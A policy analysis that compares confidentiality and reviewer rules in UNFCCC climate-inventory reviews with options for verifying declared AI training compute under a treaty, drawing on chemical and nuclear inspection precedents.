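The United States' withdrawal from the Convention could worsen the shortage of money and reviewers. A state outside the Convention does not owe a Party's share of the regular budget and has no focal point to nominate experts. American specialists could still serve if an intergovernmental organisation nominated them, but few reviewers are nominated that way. The size of the loss is uncertain. The secretariat's January figures group reviewers by region, so they do not show how many Americans served. Neither the secretariat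 in its presentation nor the lead reviewers in their May conclusions attributed any of the shortfall to the United States.

The secretariat has responded by choosing cheaper formats. Most first reviews took place in the country concerned, but for 2027 the secretariat plans only ten such visits and 70 reviews in other formats. It also gives priority to reviewers from the same region as the Party, as Jean explained to the lead reviewers in *Acquired experience and lessons learned from 2024 and 2025 reviews*. This reduces travel and may help with language. But neighbouring countries are often trading partners or rivals, so a regional team could be more lenient, or seem less neutral, than one from further away.

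### Simplified reviews and AI tools

Annex I Parties still submit an inventory every year, although their biennial transparency reports are due only every second year. In the years between reports, the secretariat does a simplified review, using automated checks of the inventory tables, and no team reads the written explanation of the methods.

The first round, in 2025, covered 41 Parties and produced 7,712 findings, an average of 188 per Party. Many of these findings were trivial. In *Assessing procedures and approaches for simplified reviews*, Torres (2026) traced some of them to the letter codes that countries enter in place of numbers, such as "NO" for a source that does not occur. Three Parties had replaced "NO" with blank cells, perhaps because of difficulties with new reporting software, and the checks recorded every change. These changes produced 1,544 findings, a fifth of the total.

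The secretariat reported that 94 per cent of the Parties were satisfied or very satisfied. This is useful evidence that the process did not burden them much, but it does not show whether the checks found their mistakes.

For the 2027 round, the lead reviewers asked for better treatment of these code changes and limited the check on trends to the latest five years, rather than the three the secretariat had proposed. They also asked for the reports to include the range of values against which the secretariat compares each implied emission factor. A reader could then see, for example, that a clinker factor of 0.45 lay below the range. The automated check, which is the cheapest form of review, still gives confidential sources the least scrutiny, because it cannot calculate the factor if a country has entered "C" for its production.

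The secretariat also explored whether AI could assess the written explanations. According to Torres, the results were not accurate enough without people to confirm them, which would have taken many hours, and the secretariat used no AI in the 2025 round. In May 2026 the lead reviewers asked it to test a few AI and other technical tools if it had the resources. A tool that produces many false findings could add to the reviewers' work, so a fair test would have to count the time people spend checking its output.

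The inventory documents in question are public. Testing AI on confidential data would be more restricted, because the Paris confidentiality code forbids reviewers to copy such data or save it in any other electronic repository. That seems to rule out pasting a producer's output figures into an outside AI service.

### The group review in Kigali

In May 2026 the secretariat and the government of Rwanda held the first centralized review for a group of least developed countries. Reviewers met in Kigali to examine the reports of Burkina Faso, Malawi, Niger and Rwanda, and officials from those countries attended in person. Several international organisations, including the UN Environment Programme and the Food and Agriculture Organization, helped.

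The event combined review with training. From 14 to 16 May, five representatives of each country practised using the electronic reporting tools. The findings were meant to inform the countries' second reports. Many developing countries had complained that they received no support in preparing for a review, and the training addressed this. The event also gave officials some of the direct contact with reviewers that a country visit would have provided.

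The lead reviewers asked the secretariat to repeat the model for other least developed countries and small island states that wanted it, and the tentative plan for 2027 includes eight such reviews. The model mainly saves travel, since one team can review several countries on one trip. A team in Kigali could question officials from Niger but could not visit their ministry and trace its records. It will be easier to judge the experiment's value once these countries submit their second reports.

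### The Article 13 code

As reviews move away from country visits, the rules for sending confidential data become more important, because a centralized or desk review team sees only what the Party sends. The current rules are in UNFCCC's *Information sensitivity, classification and handling procedures* (2025). Version 1.1 is dated 14 August 2025. The rules include the Article 13 code, named after the Paris Agreement's transparency article, and the agreement that each reviewer signs.

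| Point | 2003 code and its procedures | Article 13 code, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Information covered | Annex I inventories | Any part of the biennial transparency report or of its review |
| Transfer | On paper, separate from the inventory | Electronic, with a confidentiality label or watermark |
| Desk reviews | No access | Access through the electronic system |
| End of access | End of the review week | Completion of the review |
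| People with access | Coordinator, lead reviewers, expert for the sector | Listed staff and consultants, and team members, who need to know; managers if necessary |
| Record | Log of each document and each loan | Confidential Assets Register: year, Party, subject and category of information |
| Release | No date or procedure | After 20 years, and only with the Party's consent |
| Breach by a reviewer | No specified penalty | Removal and a ban |

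The basic bargain is the same: the Party decides what is confidential and whether reviewers may see it.

Electronic transfer suits reviews whose experts work on several continents. The system must encrypt the data and restrict access to people who need it. If the country in the clinker example sends its production figure for a desk review, the industrial processes expert can read it at home. Encryption protects the file from outsiders but can't stop an authorised reader from photographing the screen, so it doesn't meet the United States' 2002 objection about unsupervised experts.

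Longer access lets an expert reopen the file while drafting the report, which the 2003 procedures did not allow. But it also keeps the figure available for much longer, because a review can take up to a year. An expert who needed the figure only during the review week keeps access unless someone withdraws it.

The number of people who could see confidential data has also grown. The secretariat hires consultants to support reviews, some as review officers, and they sign a separate agreement each year. The 2003 procedures specified by role which reviewers could see a document. Under the new code, access depends on a judgment of each person's "need to know", which is more flexible, but a Party can be less certain in advance about who will see its data.

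The Confidential Assets Register should help the secretariat track the confidential data it holds. If the secretariat receives the clinker figure, staff record the year, the country, the subject and the kind of information, and make a separate note in the review system. After a country visit, the team may also file a summary of its discussion of confidential data, as long as the summary does not disclose the data. A later team could learn that an earlier one had seen plant records, but could not confirm that it was looking at the same records.

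Under an internal guideline of 2012, the secretariat generally declassifies confidential information automatically after 20 years, but the code exempts Paris review data. If someone asks for a document after that time, the secretariat must seek the Party's consent before releasing it. A confidentiality claim can therefore last indefinitely, as it could under the 2003 code.

UNFCCC's *Information sensitivity, classification and handling* cites a rule that a Party which combines figures to protect business or military secrets must still tell the review team about its methods, assumptions and sources. The clinker country could withhold its tonnage, but it would have to explain how it estimated the lime content. The team could then judge whether the approach was sound, but it could not repeat the multiplication or adjust the estimate as a Kyoto team might have done.

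### Penalties and the public record

Under the 2025 agreement, a reviewer who breaks its conditions loses her place on the current review and may not take part in future reviews of biennial transparency reports. Read literally, this rule covers every condition, so a reviewer who fails to warn colleagues about a delay faces the same penalty as one who leaks a company's figures. Anyone who breaches the code during a review also loses access immediately. Staff are subject to UN discipline, and a consultant's breach counts as a breach of an essential term of the contract.

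A ban is a modest penalty for an unpaid reviewer. It might embarrass her at home and end work she valued, but many experts already turn down invitations to review. A ban would hardly deter someone whose government or future employer wanted the data. Neither the code nor the agreement names anyone to investigate a suspected leak, sets a standard of proof or requires the secretariat to tell the Party what happened. If the reviewer denies the breach, she and the secretariat must try to settle the dispute amicably.

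Reviewers also have no privileges or immunities for their work unless the Party under review specifically agrees to grant them. A reviewer who disclosed the clinker figure might therefore be sued or prosecuted under national law, which could deter her more than a ban. But an honest reviewer with an unwelcome finding also has no guaranteed legal protection during a country visit from the government whose records she is checking. She might write more cautiously as a result, even if the government never threatened her.

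The rules on conflicts of interest have a similar weakness, because an expert may already have read confidential data when her conflict comes to light. If an expert declares a conflict, the secretariat moves her to another team. If the conflict comes to light only after the review has begun and no other place is available, she may stay, but she loses access to confidential information and must leave any discussion of it.

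The public record contains little evidence of how well the code has worked. The secretariat prepared an account of the code's use for the lead reviewers' meeting of September 2025. The published conclusions record only that the lead reviewers noted the account and asked the secretariat to continue. They do not give the number of confidentiality claims, refusals or breaches. The conclusions of May 2026 do not mention the code, and judging by their titles, none of the meeting papers listed in UNFCCC's *Third Meeting of Lead Reviewers of Biennial Transparency Reports (BTR)* (2026) is about it.

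The request to continue suggests that the lead reviewers saw no urgent need to change the procedures, but it does not rule out leaks. Someone can pass on a production figure in conversation, and a company that learned a rival knew its output could not easily tell whether the source was a reviewer, a ministry official or one of its own staff. Even if nothing leaked, that would not prove the code was strong, since Parties may have shared very little that was worth stealing.

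The register could provide part of the answer. The secretariat could publish how many Parties claim confidentiality for each kind of source, as it did in 2003, along with how many breaches were suspected and how many were confirmed. The code does not require it to publish any of these figures.

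## Checking training compute without exposing training logs

The confidential data in a climate review is usually a single figure, such as a cement plant's output. A training log is much larger and may run to millions of entries. Most of these have no bearing on how much compute the run used, so a treaty body checking only declared training compute would not need to see them. It would still need to see the remaining entries and have some reason to believe they were accurate.

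*Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the UN's scientific advisers, defines verification as the ability to confirm claims about an AI system, including the size and speed of the computing resources behind it, without compromising security or proprietary information.

### What a training log holds

Developers keep logs in different forms, but a full record of a run would normally include these entries:

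| Entry | Does a compute check need it? | What a competitor could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Type and number of chips | Yes | Size and cost of the project |
| Start, stoppages and end | Yes | Reliability of the cluster |
| Utilisation, or the time each training step took | Yes | Engineering skill and cost per model |
| Number format, such as 8-bit or 16-bit | Usually | Methods of saving compute |
| Number of parameters and amount of data processed | To check the utilisation | Size of the model and how long it trained |
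| Architecture | In part | Design of the model |
| Data mixture | No | Which sources the developer values |
| Learning rate and other settings | No | Results of expensive experiments |
| Errors and test scores during training | No | Quality of the model before release |

Utilisation is the hardest of these figures to check, because nobody reads it off a meter. The developer works it out by comparing the operations the model needed with those the chips could have done at full speed. In a standard language model, every parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) takes part in processing every token (a word or part of a word). Training such a model takes about six operations per parameter per token, so:

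Utilisation = (6 × parameters × tokens per second) ÷ (number of chips × maximum speed)

To check the percentage, a reviewer therefore needs the model's size and the speed at which it processed data, both of which the developer may want to hide. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these the reviewer also needs to know part of the architecture. The developer could hide the separate figures by disclosing only the product of parameters and tokens, but the reviewer would have to take that product on trust.

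A chip's maximum speed depends on the number format it uses. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can do about 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic and about twice as many in 8-bit arithmetic. A reviewer who assumed the wrong format could get the estimate of training compute wrong by a factor of two.

A treaty would need to define "operation", because chips often repeat a calculation during training when that is quicker than fetching the earlier result from memory. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research institute RAND, distinguishes a measure of utilisation that counts only unique operations from one that also counts the repeats. If the treaty did not choose between them, two honest parties could calculate different totals for the same run.

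### An invented run near the threshold

In an invented example, a treaty sets a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and a developer declares a training run on 25,000 H100 chips that lasted 110 days at 40 per cent utilisation.

Maximum speed = 25,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 = 2.47 × 10^19 FLOP per second

Running time = 110 × 86,400 = about 9.5 million seconds

Compute at 40 per cent = 2.47 × 10^19 × 9.5 million × 0.40 = about 9.4 × 10^25 FLOP

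Compute at 45 per cent = about 1.06 × 10^26 FLOP

The run crosses the threshold at a utilisation of 42.6 per cent. If both sides agree on the chips and the dates, their dispute is about the utilisation record, and the reviewers need that record and the figures behind it rather than the whole log. The record also needs to be accurate, because a true total only about 6 per cent above the declared one would cross the threshold.

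If the model has a trillion parameters, 40 per cent utilisation corresponds to about 1.65 million tokens per second, or 15.7 trillion tokens over the whole run. At 45 per cent, the total would be 17.6 trillion. A developer that ran at 45 per cent but reported 40 would have to hide about two trillion tokens, a ninth of the training.

The reviewers could try to avoid the log by counting chip-hours. The run used 25,000 chips × 110 days × 24 hours = 66 million chip-hours. Baker and colleagues propose assuming that the developer used its chips efficiently, then testing whether the declared work accounts for all the hours. They note that developers commonly reach about 50 per cent utilisation in training. At that rate, the declared 9.4 × 10^25 FLOP would take only about 53 million chip-hours. The remaining 13 million would be enough for another 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which would take the total over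 the threshold. However, an honest developer with a less efficient cluster would also fall under suspicion, and the reviewers could not clear it using chip-hours alone.

Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifying side estimate what efficiency that cluster can achieve, or help the developer reach the assumed efficiency. A simpler treaty could limit chip-hours instead of FLOP, adjusted for chip type. Reviewers would then no longer need the utilisation record, but the most efficient developers could do more training under the same limit.

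### Files held by an international secretariat

The simplest way to give reviewers access would be to copy the climate reviews. The developer would extract the entries on chips, running time and utilisation, and its government would mark them as confidential. An international secretariat would then store them for a few reviewers to read. With one row for each hour, the extract for the invented run would have only 2,640 rows.

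A rival could learn from even this small file how large and efficient the developer's cluster was, and roughly what the model cost. If the developer added the parameter and token counts so reviewers could check the utilisation, everyone with access would learn those too. The secretariat would hold the same data for every major developer, and that collection would be a far more attractive target for spies than cement statistics. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group, observes that a scheme suitable for road traffic data may be impractical for state secrets.

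The method would work today at any scale, but it gives little protection against a false log. Reviewers could check that the columns multiply correctly and that the speeds are plausible for the chips, but a developer that lowered every utilisation figure from 45 to 40 per cent and reduced the token counts to match would pass both checks.

Other treaties protect such files more strictly than the climate code does. The secretariat of the OPCW, which implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, holds declarations about commercial chemical plants. The *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* limits access within the organisation to people who need to know, and it requires the Director-General to report every year on how the rules have worked. Guidance from OPCW (2008) links the level of protection to each item's sensitivity, so staff can guard a plant's address less closely than its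 production process. A body that checked compute could likewise protect chip numbers less strictly than model sizes.

Unlike the Paris climate code, the Convention also specifies who acts after a suspected leak. The Director-General must investigate, and OPCW's *Recommendations for Procedures to Be Followed in Case of Breaches* (2019) refers to a separate commission for settling disputes about confidentiality. AI developers would probably want both arrangements before sending anything, although a commission can only assign blame for a leak, not make a model's size secret again.

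The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, has made similar promises for decades. NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reproduces the agency's 1965 inspection rules, which require it to take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets. Even so, in a 2021 letter that the IAEA published, Iran's ambassador raised concerns about the agency's protection of confidential information. A complaint does not prove a leak, but a government that doesn't trust an agency to protect its data can cite the complaint as a reason to send less.

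### Confidentiality in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act already requires developers that offer general-purpose AI models in the European Union to document their training compute, training time and energy consumption, and to give this documentation to the European Commission's AI Office on request. They must also notify the Commission when a model's training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The invented run would be at least nine times that level, so the difference between 40 and 45 per cent would not affect the duty to notify.

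In return, Article 78 of the Act requires officials to protect trade secrets, including source code, and to request only data that is strictly necessary for their task. They must also secure the data and delete it once they no longer need it, whereas the climate secretariat may keep a confidential figure indefinitely. Deletion reduces the damage a later break-in could do, but officials could not then reopen the file if new evidence suggested that the log was false. As a compromise, they could return the file to the developer and keep only a digital fingerprint of it, which would reveal any later change.

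The Act alone would not let an international body see the data. Article 78 allows the Commission and EU governments to exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries if they have an agreement that guarantees adequate secrecy. A treaty secretariat may not count as such a regulator, so the EU would probably need a new legal basis for sharing data with one. The Act also does not cover AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, which are the systems rival states would have most reason to want checked.

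### Reading the log at the developer's site

A developer could keep the training log on its own premises and let reviewers inspect it there. The closest precedent is managed access, in which the host shields sensitive items but must still let inspectors check compliance. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for it in challenge inspections, which one state can demand at short notice on another's territory. The host may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also let inspectors choose a few buildings at random instead of opening them all. If it withholds full access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to prove compliance in another way.

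The OPCW also requires inspectors to take away as little confidential information as possible. However, no state demanded a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years. Inspectors have practised managed access in exercises, but there is little evidence of how it would work against a hostile host.

The nuclear rules similarly let a state keep especially sensitive plant design documents on its own premises, provided that the agency can re-examine them there. The American regulator, the NRC, lets companies request this treatment if they identify the document and give full reasons. The regulator then weighs the company's competitive position against the country's duty to cooperate with the agency, a step that the climate codes lack.

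Under managed access, two reviewers of the invented run might sit at a computer that the developer controls. The screen would show the chip numbers, times and utilisation, with the other columns hidden. The reviewers would choose 50 hours at random and ask for the step times in each. To check the utilisation, one reviewer would see the parameter and token counts for a few of those hours. The reviewers would leave with a signed sheet of totals and no copies.

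Escorts and covered screens can stop reviewers from taking a dataset or a model, but not from remembering that the model has a trillion parameters. Managed access therefore protects large files better than facts that are easy to remember, which include several of the numbers that matter for compute. The developer could round these numbers, but in the invented case the total would have to stay accurate to within 6 per cent.

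Reviewers could miss a false log because the developer controls what they see. The developer could prepare a second log for visitors, with every figure lowered by a ninth, and reviewers who picked 50 hours at random would see only false figures. To detect this, they would have to compare the figures with a record the developer could not easily rewrite, such as readings from a sealed electricity meter. Baker and colleagues describe how nuclear inspectors read the logs of monitoring devices on site while the facility's owner supervises, and suggest the same practice for data centres.

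Governments could also start site visits sooner than the other methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, four include cryptographic proof of training, and only three include repeating declared work on other computers. The main obstacle to visits is that governments and developers have to agree to let foreigners in. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines the nuclear agency's tools one by one as possible models for AI.

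### A jointly trusted computer

Reviewers would see less confidential information if a computer read the log and released only the answer. Much of the work on this idea goes back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which proposes that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights (the values of its parameters). The developer would keep enough information about the run to prove how it arrived at those weights, and governments would track the supply of chips so that nobody could build up a large hidden stock.

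Baker and colleagues describe a "trusted cluster" that could do the checking. It is a small computing centre that both sides guard, each against the other. For the invented run, the steps would be:

1. During training, the developer saves its data, its code and regular checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model.
2. The reviewers supply the cluster's chips and make sure that nobody tampers with them. The developer controls the room around the cluster and every connection out of it.
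3. The developer loads its records. The cluster picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random and repeats the training between them.
4. The cluster compares its results with the saved checkpoints and counts the operations.
5. It releases a short answer, such as "below the threshold" or "not confirmed".

If everything works, the reviewers never see the size of the model. The developer can inspect the outgoing message to confirm that it contains only the answer, and can block radio signals from the room. Somebody could still bribe a guard, but the developer already runs that risk in its own data centres.

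Repeating part of the training makes it hard to invent a run, but it's less effective at catching omissions. Suppose the developer saved 1,000 checkpoints at equal intervals, cut two trillion tokens from the middle and joined the ends. The computer would find the join only if it happened to repeat that one interval. Repeating 50 intervals would give it a 5 per cent chance of finding the join and would take about 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 138 days on a cluster of 1,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation.

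Baker and colleagues also recommend running tests that need little compute on every interval, such as checking for sudden jumps in the weights. They suggest requiring a declared training history for any model in large-scale use. Otherwise a developer could declare an early checkpoint as the finished model and leave out the last ninth of training.

A developer could also cheat through its own code, for example with a program that appears to train a model but copies in weights calculated earlier. Reviewers could require the code to follow the usual structure of training and have the trusted computer test each part separately. The known defences have had only limited experimental testing, and none rules out a new kind of attack.

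Honest developers can also fail the test. Chips round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different answer. The trusted computer has to distinguish these small differences from signs of cheating. The infrastructure Google DeepMind used for its first Gemini models avoided this problem, but many developers' systems do not. Reinforcement learning is also harder to check, because the model may produce its own data during training, while one of the main defences requires a random order of data fixed in advance.

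No such cluster exists for rival states. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order" and think most of the methods they examined need years of research. Parts of the idea are closer to use. In a pilot between willing partners, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran confidential safety tests with the developer Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined on chips designed to keep each party's data from the other. The pilot tested a model's behaviour, not the record of a training run.

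### Cryptographic and hardware proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The developer would first commit to its data and starting weights by publishing a fingerprint that matches only them. It would then prove that each training step followed correctly from the one before. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), a developer can combine the proofs of individual steps into one certificate for the whole run. In principle, the certificate could show that the steps took fewer than 10^26 operations and disclose nothing else.

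The same paper describes a kind of proof that takes less computation and shows that a finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs chosen by an auditor. The computation required does not rise with the number of training steps. However, the proof cannot settle a dispute about training compute, because two models with the same score may have been trained with very different amounts of it.

A developer would find it very hard to get a false log past a sound proof of every training step. But it could prove one run honestly and keep another secret, since the proof covers only the training the developer submits.

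Full proofs require too much computation to use at frontier scale for now. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes one of the newer systems and gives estimates for 14 model configurations, from 125 million to 13 billion parameters. The estimates come from adding up measurements of separate operations rather than proving a complete run, and the test used synthetic data and one 512-token sequence at a time. The invented run would involve about 31 billion such sequences and a model 77 times as large as the biggest in the test.

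A lighter approach records fingerprints of the training as it happens. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a program that runs beside the training system and turns the run into a public record that outsiders can check with little computation. The paper assumes that a cheat controls the training code, data, memory and storage, but has only an ordinary user's privileges. A government that owned the data centre could also tamper with the machines.

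Chip makers could build the check into the hardware. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes devices attached to AI chips that could confirm that a run met agreed limits without revealing its exact parameters. Alternatively, the chips themselves could sign certificates of their work. Very little information would leak, but a rival state would have to trust whoever designed and built the hardware. Existing chip security has a poor record. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technology. They estimate that replacing four million H100s with more secure chips would cost about US$120 billion.

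*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device meant to avoid the need for a chip that both sides trust. The device would sit on every cable between an AI cluster and the outside world and record a fingerprint of all the data that passed. Reviewers would receive only the fingerprints, and a passive splitter in the optical fibre would let the developer see exactly what they received. Reviewers could later pick a fingerprint and ask the developer to send the matching data to a secure facility for checking. The device would also remove hidden signals from the timing and labelling of the data.

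The design makes it harder to take the results of an undeclared run out of the building, but it does not stop the run or count the operations inside. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, so the design may be much closer to a practical test than full proofs of training are.

### Proving that a log is genuine

Encryption can keep a training log secret, but it doesn't show that the entries match what the chips did. If a treaty body published every log, outsiders might spot inconsistencies, but the developers would lose their secrets. If it instead kept the logs in a perfectly secure archive, it might protect false figures for years.

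The developer in the invented case could send the secretariat a fingerprint of each day's log during the run. If the developer changed the log for day 40 after a reviewer asked about it, the fingerprint would no longer match. But the developer could have written 40 per cent instead of 45 on day 40 itself, so the reviewers also need records from other people or instruments.

| Record | Which figure it tests | What it leaves open |
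|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases and shipments | Type and number of chips | Where the chips ran, and whether the developer rented more |
| Electricity use | When the chips ran and roughly how hard | Whether they were training a model |
| A cloud provider's bills | Chip-hours | Utilisation |
| Interviews with staff | Whether the declared run matches what employees saw | Whether they are telling the truth |

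Electricity records would be a good way to confirm the dates. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10,000 H100s with a data centre of about 10 megawatts. At that rate, the example run would draw about 25 megawatts and use about 66 gigawatt-hours over 110 days. If the log showed a six-hour stoppage on day 40, power use should fall during the same six hours. Smaller variations could help too. When Meta trained Llama 3, speed varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day. Someone fabricating an entire log would have to reproduce such patterns in both the log and the electricity records.

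A developer that lowered every utilisation figure by the same proportion would leave the pattern intact. To catch it, the reviewers would have to convert energy into operations, which Baker and colleagues express roughly as:

Operations = energy used × operations per unit of energy

The second figure changes with the type of calculation, the temperature and the speed of the chips, so the estimate may well be out by more than the 6 per cent that matters here. Electricity use alone also cannot show that the chips were training a model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that climate simulations and other heavy computing can produce similar demand, and it found no published study of how often power-based detection gives false alarms.

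Reviewers might get closer by combining two methods: asking the developer to repeat a short stretch of the original run on the same chips, then both timing the steps and reading the power meter. The step times would give the utilisation for that stretch. If the developer deliberately ran slowly to show 40 per cent utilisation, the chips would probably draw less power than in the original run. The developer could add useless calculations to raise the power again, so the trusted computer or a careful inspection of the code would still be useful. No one has publicly tested this combination at frontier scale, but it uses equipment that data centres already have.

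A cloud provider's records would help if the developer rented its chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for providers to count each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings as the total approaches a regulatory threshold. The providers would not need to see the customer's data or code. The count is less convincing when one company owns both the provider and the developer, or when the same government directs them.

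Staff are another source of evidence that a developer cannot easily alter. Published contributor lists name 287 people for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. Baker and colleagues suggest that employees visit an office secured by the verifying side and check the declaration against what they know of the run. An engineer who had watched the cluster reach 45 per cent for three months would notice the lower figure in the declaration. Representatives of both sides could supervise the room without seeing the screen, and a digital fingerprint of the declaration would confirm that the employee had seen the same version as the reviewers. But a state could give the real figures to only a few loyal people, and automation may reduce the number of engineers who know them.

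Reviewers can use purchase records to check the first figure in the calculation, the number of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them, but had identified the buildings for only 15 per cent. Of the chips it could not trace to a company, it attributed 1.12 million to China. The other 3.4 million belonged to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Those 3.4 million chips would be enough for more than 130 clusters as large as the one in the example.

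A genuine log of a declared run is no evidence about those other chips. Satellites can reliably find a data centre of more than about 10 megawatts, so a second site with 25,000 H100s would be hard to hide. A developer that split the work between several smaller sites would have a better chance of avoiding detection. Scher and Thiergart think monitors should track chips from the factory instead of relying on a search for buildings.

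## Choosing reviewers whom rival states would accept

Every method of checking a training run needs people whom both sides trust, whether to read entries on the developer's screen or to guard a jointly trusted computer. The climate reviews offer limited help in choosing these people. The UNFCCC's Article 13 code says an expert has a conflict of interest when her "personal interests" interfere with her duties or impartiality, and gives the example of work on the report of the Party under review. Before joining a team, the expert ticks a box to state whether she has a potential conflict and explains any she declares.

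The form has no question about whether her government or employer would gain from what she reads. The risk is small for a cement figure. A leaked output figure might help another producer set its prices, but few governments would go to much trouble to get it.

A government would have far more use for a training log. It could pass a rival's utilisation figures or training settings to its own developers, or use them to judge how far ahead the rival was. A reviewer might share the data without being bribed, either because she saw it as a patriotic duty or because the law obliged her to answer her government's questions. Reviewers' employers matter too, because many people who can judge a utilisation record learned to do so at a company that trains large models.

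Rivalry between states can also distort a review's findings. A reviewer from a rival state might win approval at home for accusing the state under review, and a reviewer from an allied state might win it for reporting no problems. A test of personal interests will miss these incentives if the reviewer has no personal stake in the result.

### Who could sit on the team

Suppose one state hosts the developer of the invented run, and that state's main rival doubts the declared total of 9.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Nobody has yet had to staff a compute review between rivals, so any judgment of the options rests on reasoning rather than experience.

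| Option | What the reviewed state gains | What the rival loses |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude the rival's nationals | Nobody who answers to the rival sees the log | A witness of its own |
| Pair lead reviewers from the two states | A finding that the rival's own expert has signed | Control of the finding, which the other lead reviewer can block |
| Use reviewers from neutral countries | Less risk that its secrets go straight to the rival | A witness of its own, and probably some expertise |
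| Employ permanent international staff | Reviewers whom an employer can discipline | Fresh eyes, if the same few people check every run |
| Let the reviewed state refuse named reviewers | Protection from individuals it distrusts | Perhaps the reviewers most likely to find a problem |

Excluding a rival's nationals would extend the climate rule that bars reviewers from reviewing their own country. But someone would have to decide which states are rivals. If the reviewed state decided, it could name every country with a serious AI industry, leaving only reviewers who would struggle to understand the log. A treaty could limit the state to naming one or two countries. Nationality is also a rough guide to loyalty. The rule might exclude an engineer who left the rival state as a child but admit a citizen of a close ally that shares intelligence with it.

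The climate reviews pair lead reviewers from industrialised and developing countries, and neither may come from the Party under review. Pairing an expert from the reviewed state with one from its rival would mean dropping that ban. It would do more to make the finding credible than to keep the log secret. If the rival's own expert signed a finding of "below the threshold", her government would find it hard to dismiss the review as biased, but she would also know whatever she had seen on the screen. Pairing is therefore better suited to a jointly trusted computer, which gives the reviewers only a short answer, than to managed access, where a reviewer can memorise the size of a model.

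A consensus rule would let either lead reviewer block the finding. If the reviewed state's expert rejected "not confirmed" and the rival state's expert rejected "below the threshold", the team would report nothing. A paired team would need a way to publish its disagreement.

Reviewers from other countries could avoid this deadlock if both states accepted them as neutral. But a country with AI specialists may buy its chips from one rival, host data centres for the other or depend on either for its defence. The two states could instead strike names from a common list until only people acceptable to both remained. However, some people would remain on the list because neither government expected them to cause trouble, which is a poor reason to choose someone to look for false logs.

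Permanent staff would not depend on a ministry at home for their careers, and their employer could dismiss them for a leak. But they would still have nationalities, and some would hope to work for a developer or a government later. The chemical and nuclear inspectorates employ their own inspectors, and governments have still objected to individual inspectors.

### How inspectorates handle refusals

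The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* lets each member state reject individual inspectors, subject to time limits. The secretariat sends every state the names, nationalities, ranks and qualifications of proposed inspectors. An inspector counts as accepted unless the state objects in writing within 30 days of acknowledging the list. The state does not have to give a reason. It may later object to an inspector it had accepted, but that objection takes effect only after 30 days.

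Once the secretariat has announced an inspection, the state may not try to remove anyone from the team, so a government cannot strike out a specialist it fears when it sees her name. If the state objected to her on 1 March and the secretariat announced an inspection for 20 March with her on the team, she could still take part. States must also give accepted inspectors multiple-entry visas valid for at least two years, so they should not get a second chance to refuse them at the border.

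A state must accept enough inspectors to allow for rotation. If its refusals hamper the work, the head of the secretariat refers the matter to the Executive Council, a committee of member states.

In 2021 Syria refused a visa to a member of the OPCW's Declaration Assessment Team, which had been trying to resolve gaps in Syria's account of its chemical weapons. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2021), the secretariat proposed talks in Damascus from 18 May. Syria first replied in August and agreed to talks in October, but then refused entry to the team member, who had worked there on multiple occasions over the previous seven years. The secretariat answered that Syria had no right to choose the secretariat's experts. On 23 September it confirmed that it would not send the team, and offered a short meeting in The Hague, which it said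 could not replace work in Syria.

Syria's representative defended the refusal at a United Nations meeting, saying that the expert had not been objective and could easily be replaced. According to the United Nations, Syria in later correspondence made excluding the team's lead technical expert a condition for resuming talks, and the two sides agreed to exchange letters for the time being. A reduced team eventually made two limited visits of about a week each, but the United Nations recorded that the planned round of talks had still not taken place. A possible resolution emerged only after the government changed. Global Issues' *Syria* (2025) reports that the OPCW's head visited Damascus that February and called the visit "a reset" after 11 years of obstruction.

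The secretariat had good reason to hold firm, because other experts would have noticed if Syria could remove a colleague who asked awkward questions. But it lost access as a result, and it still could not accept Syria's declaration as accurate and complete. The cancellation came 128 days after the first proposed date, while the invented training run took 110 days. A state that delayed compute reviewers for as long could finish another run before they arrived.

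Iran had a clearer legal right when it withdrew its acceptance of several nuclear inspectors in September 2023. In *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran*, the IAEA's head, Grossi (2023), said that Iran had removed about a third of the agency's core group of most experienced inspectors for the country, including some with unique knowledge of uranium enrichment. He condemned the step but acknowledged that Iran's safeguards agreement formally permitted it.

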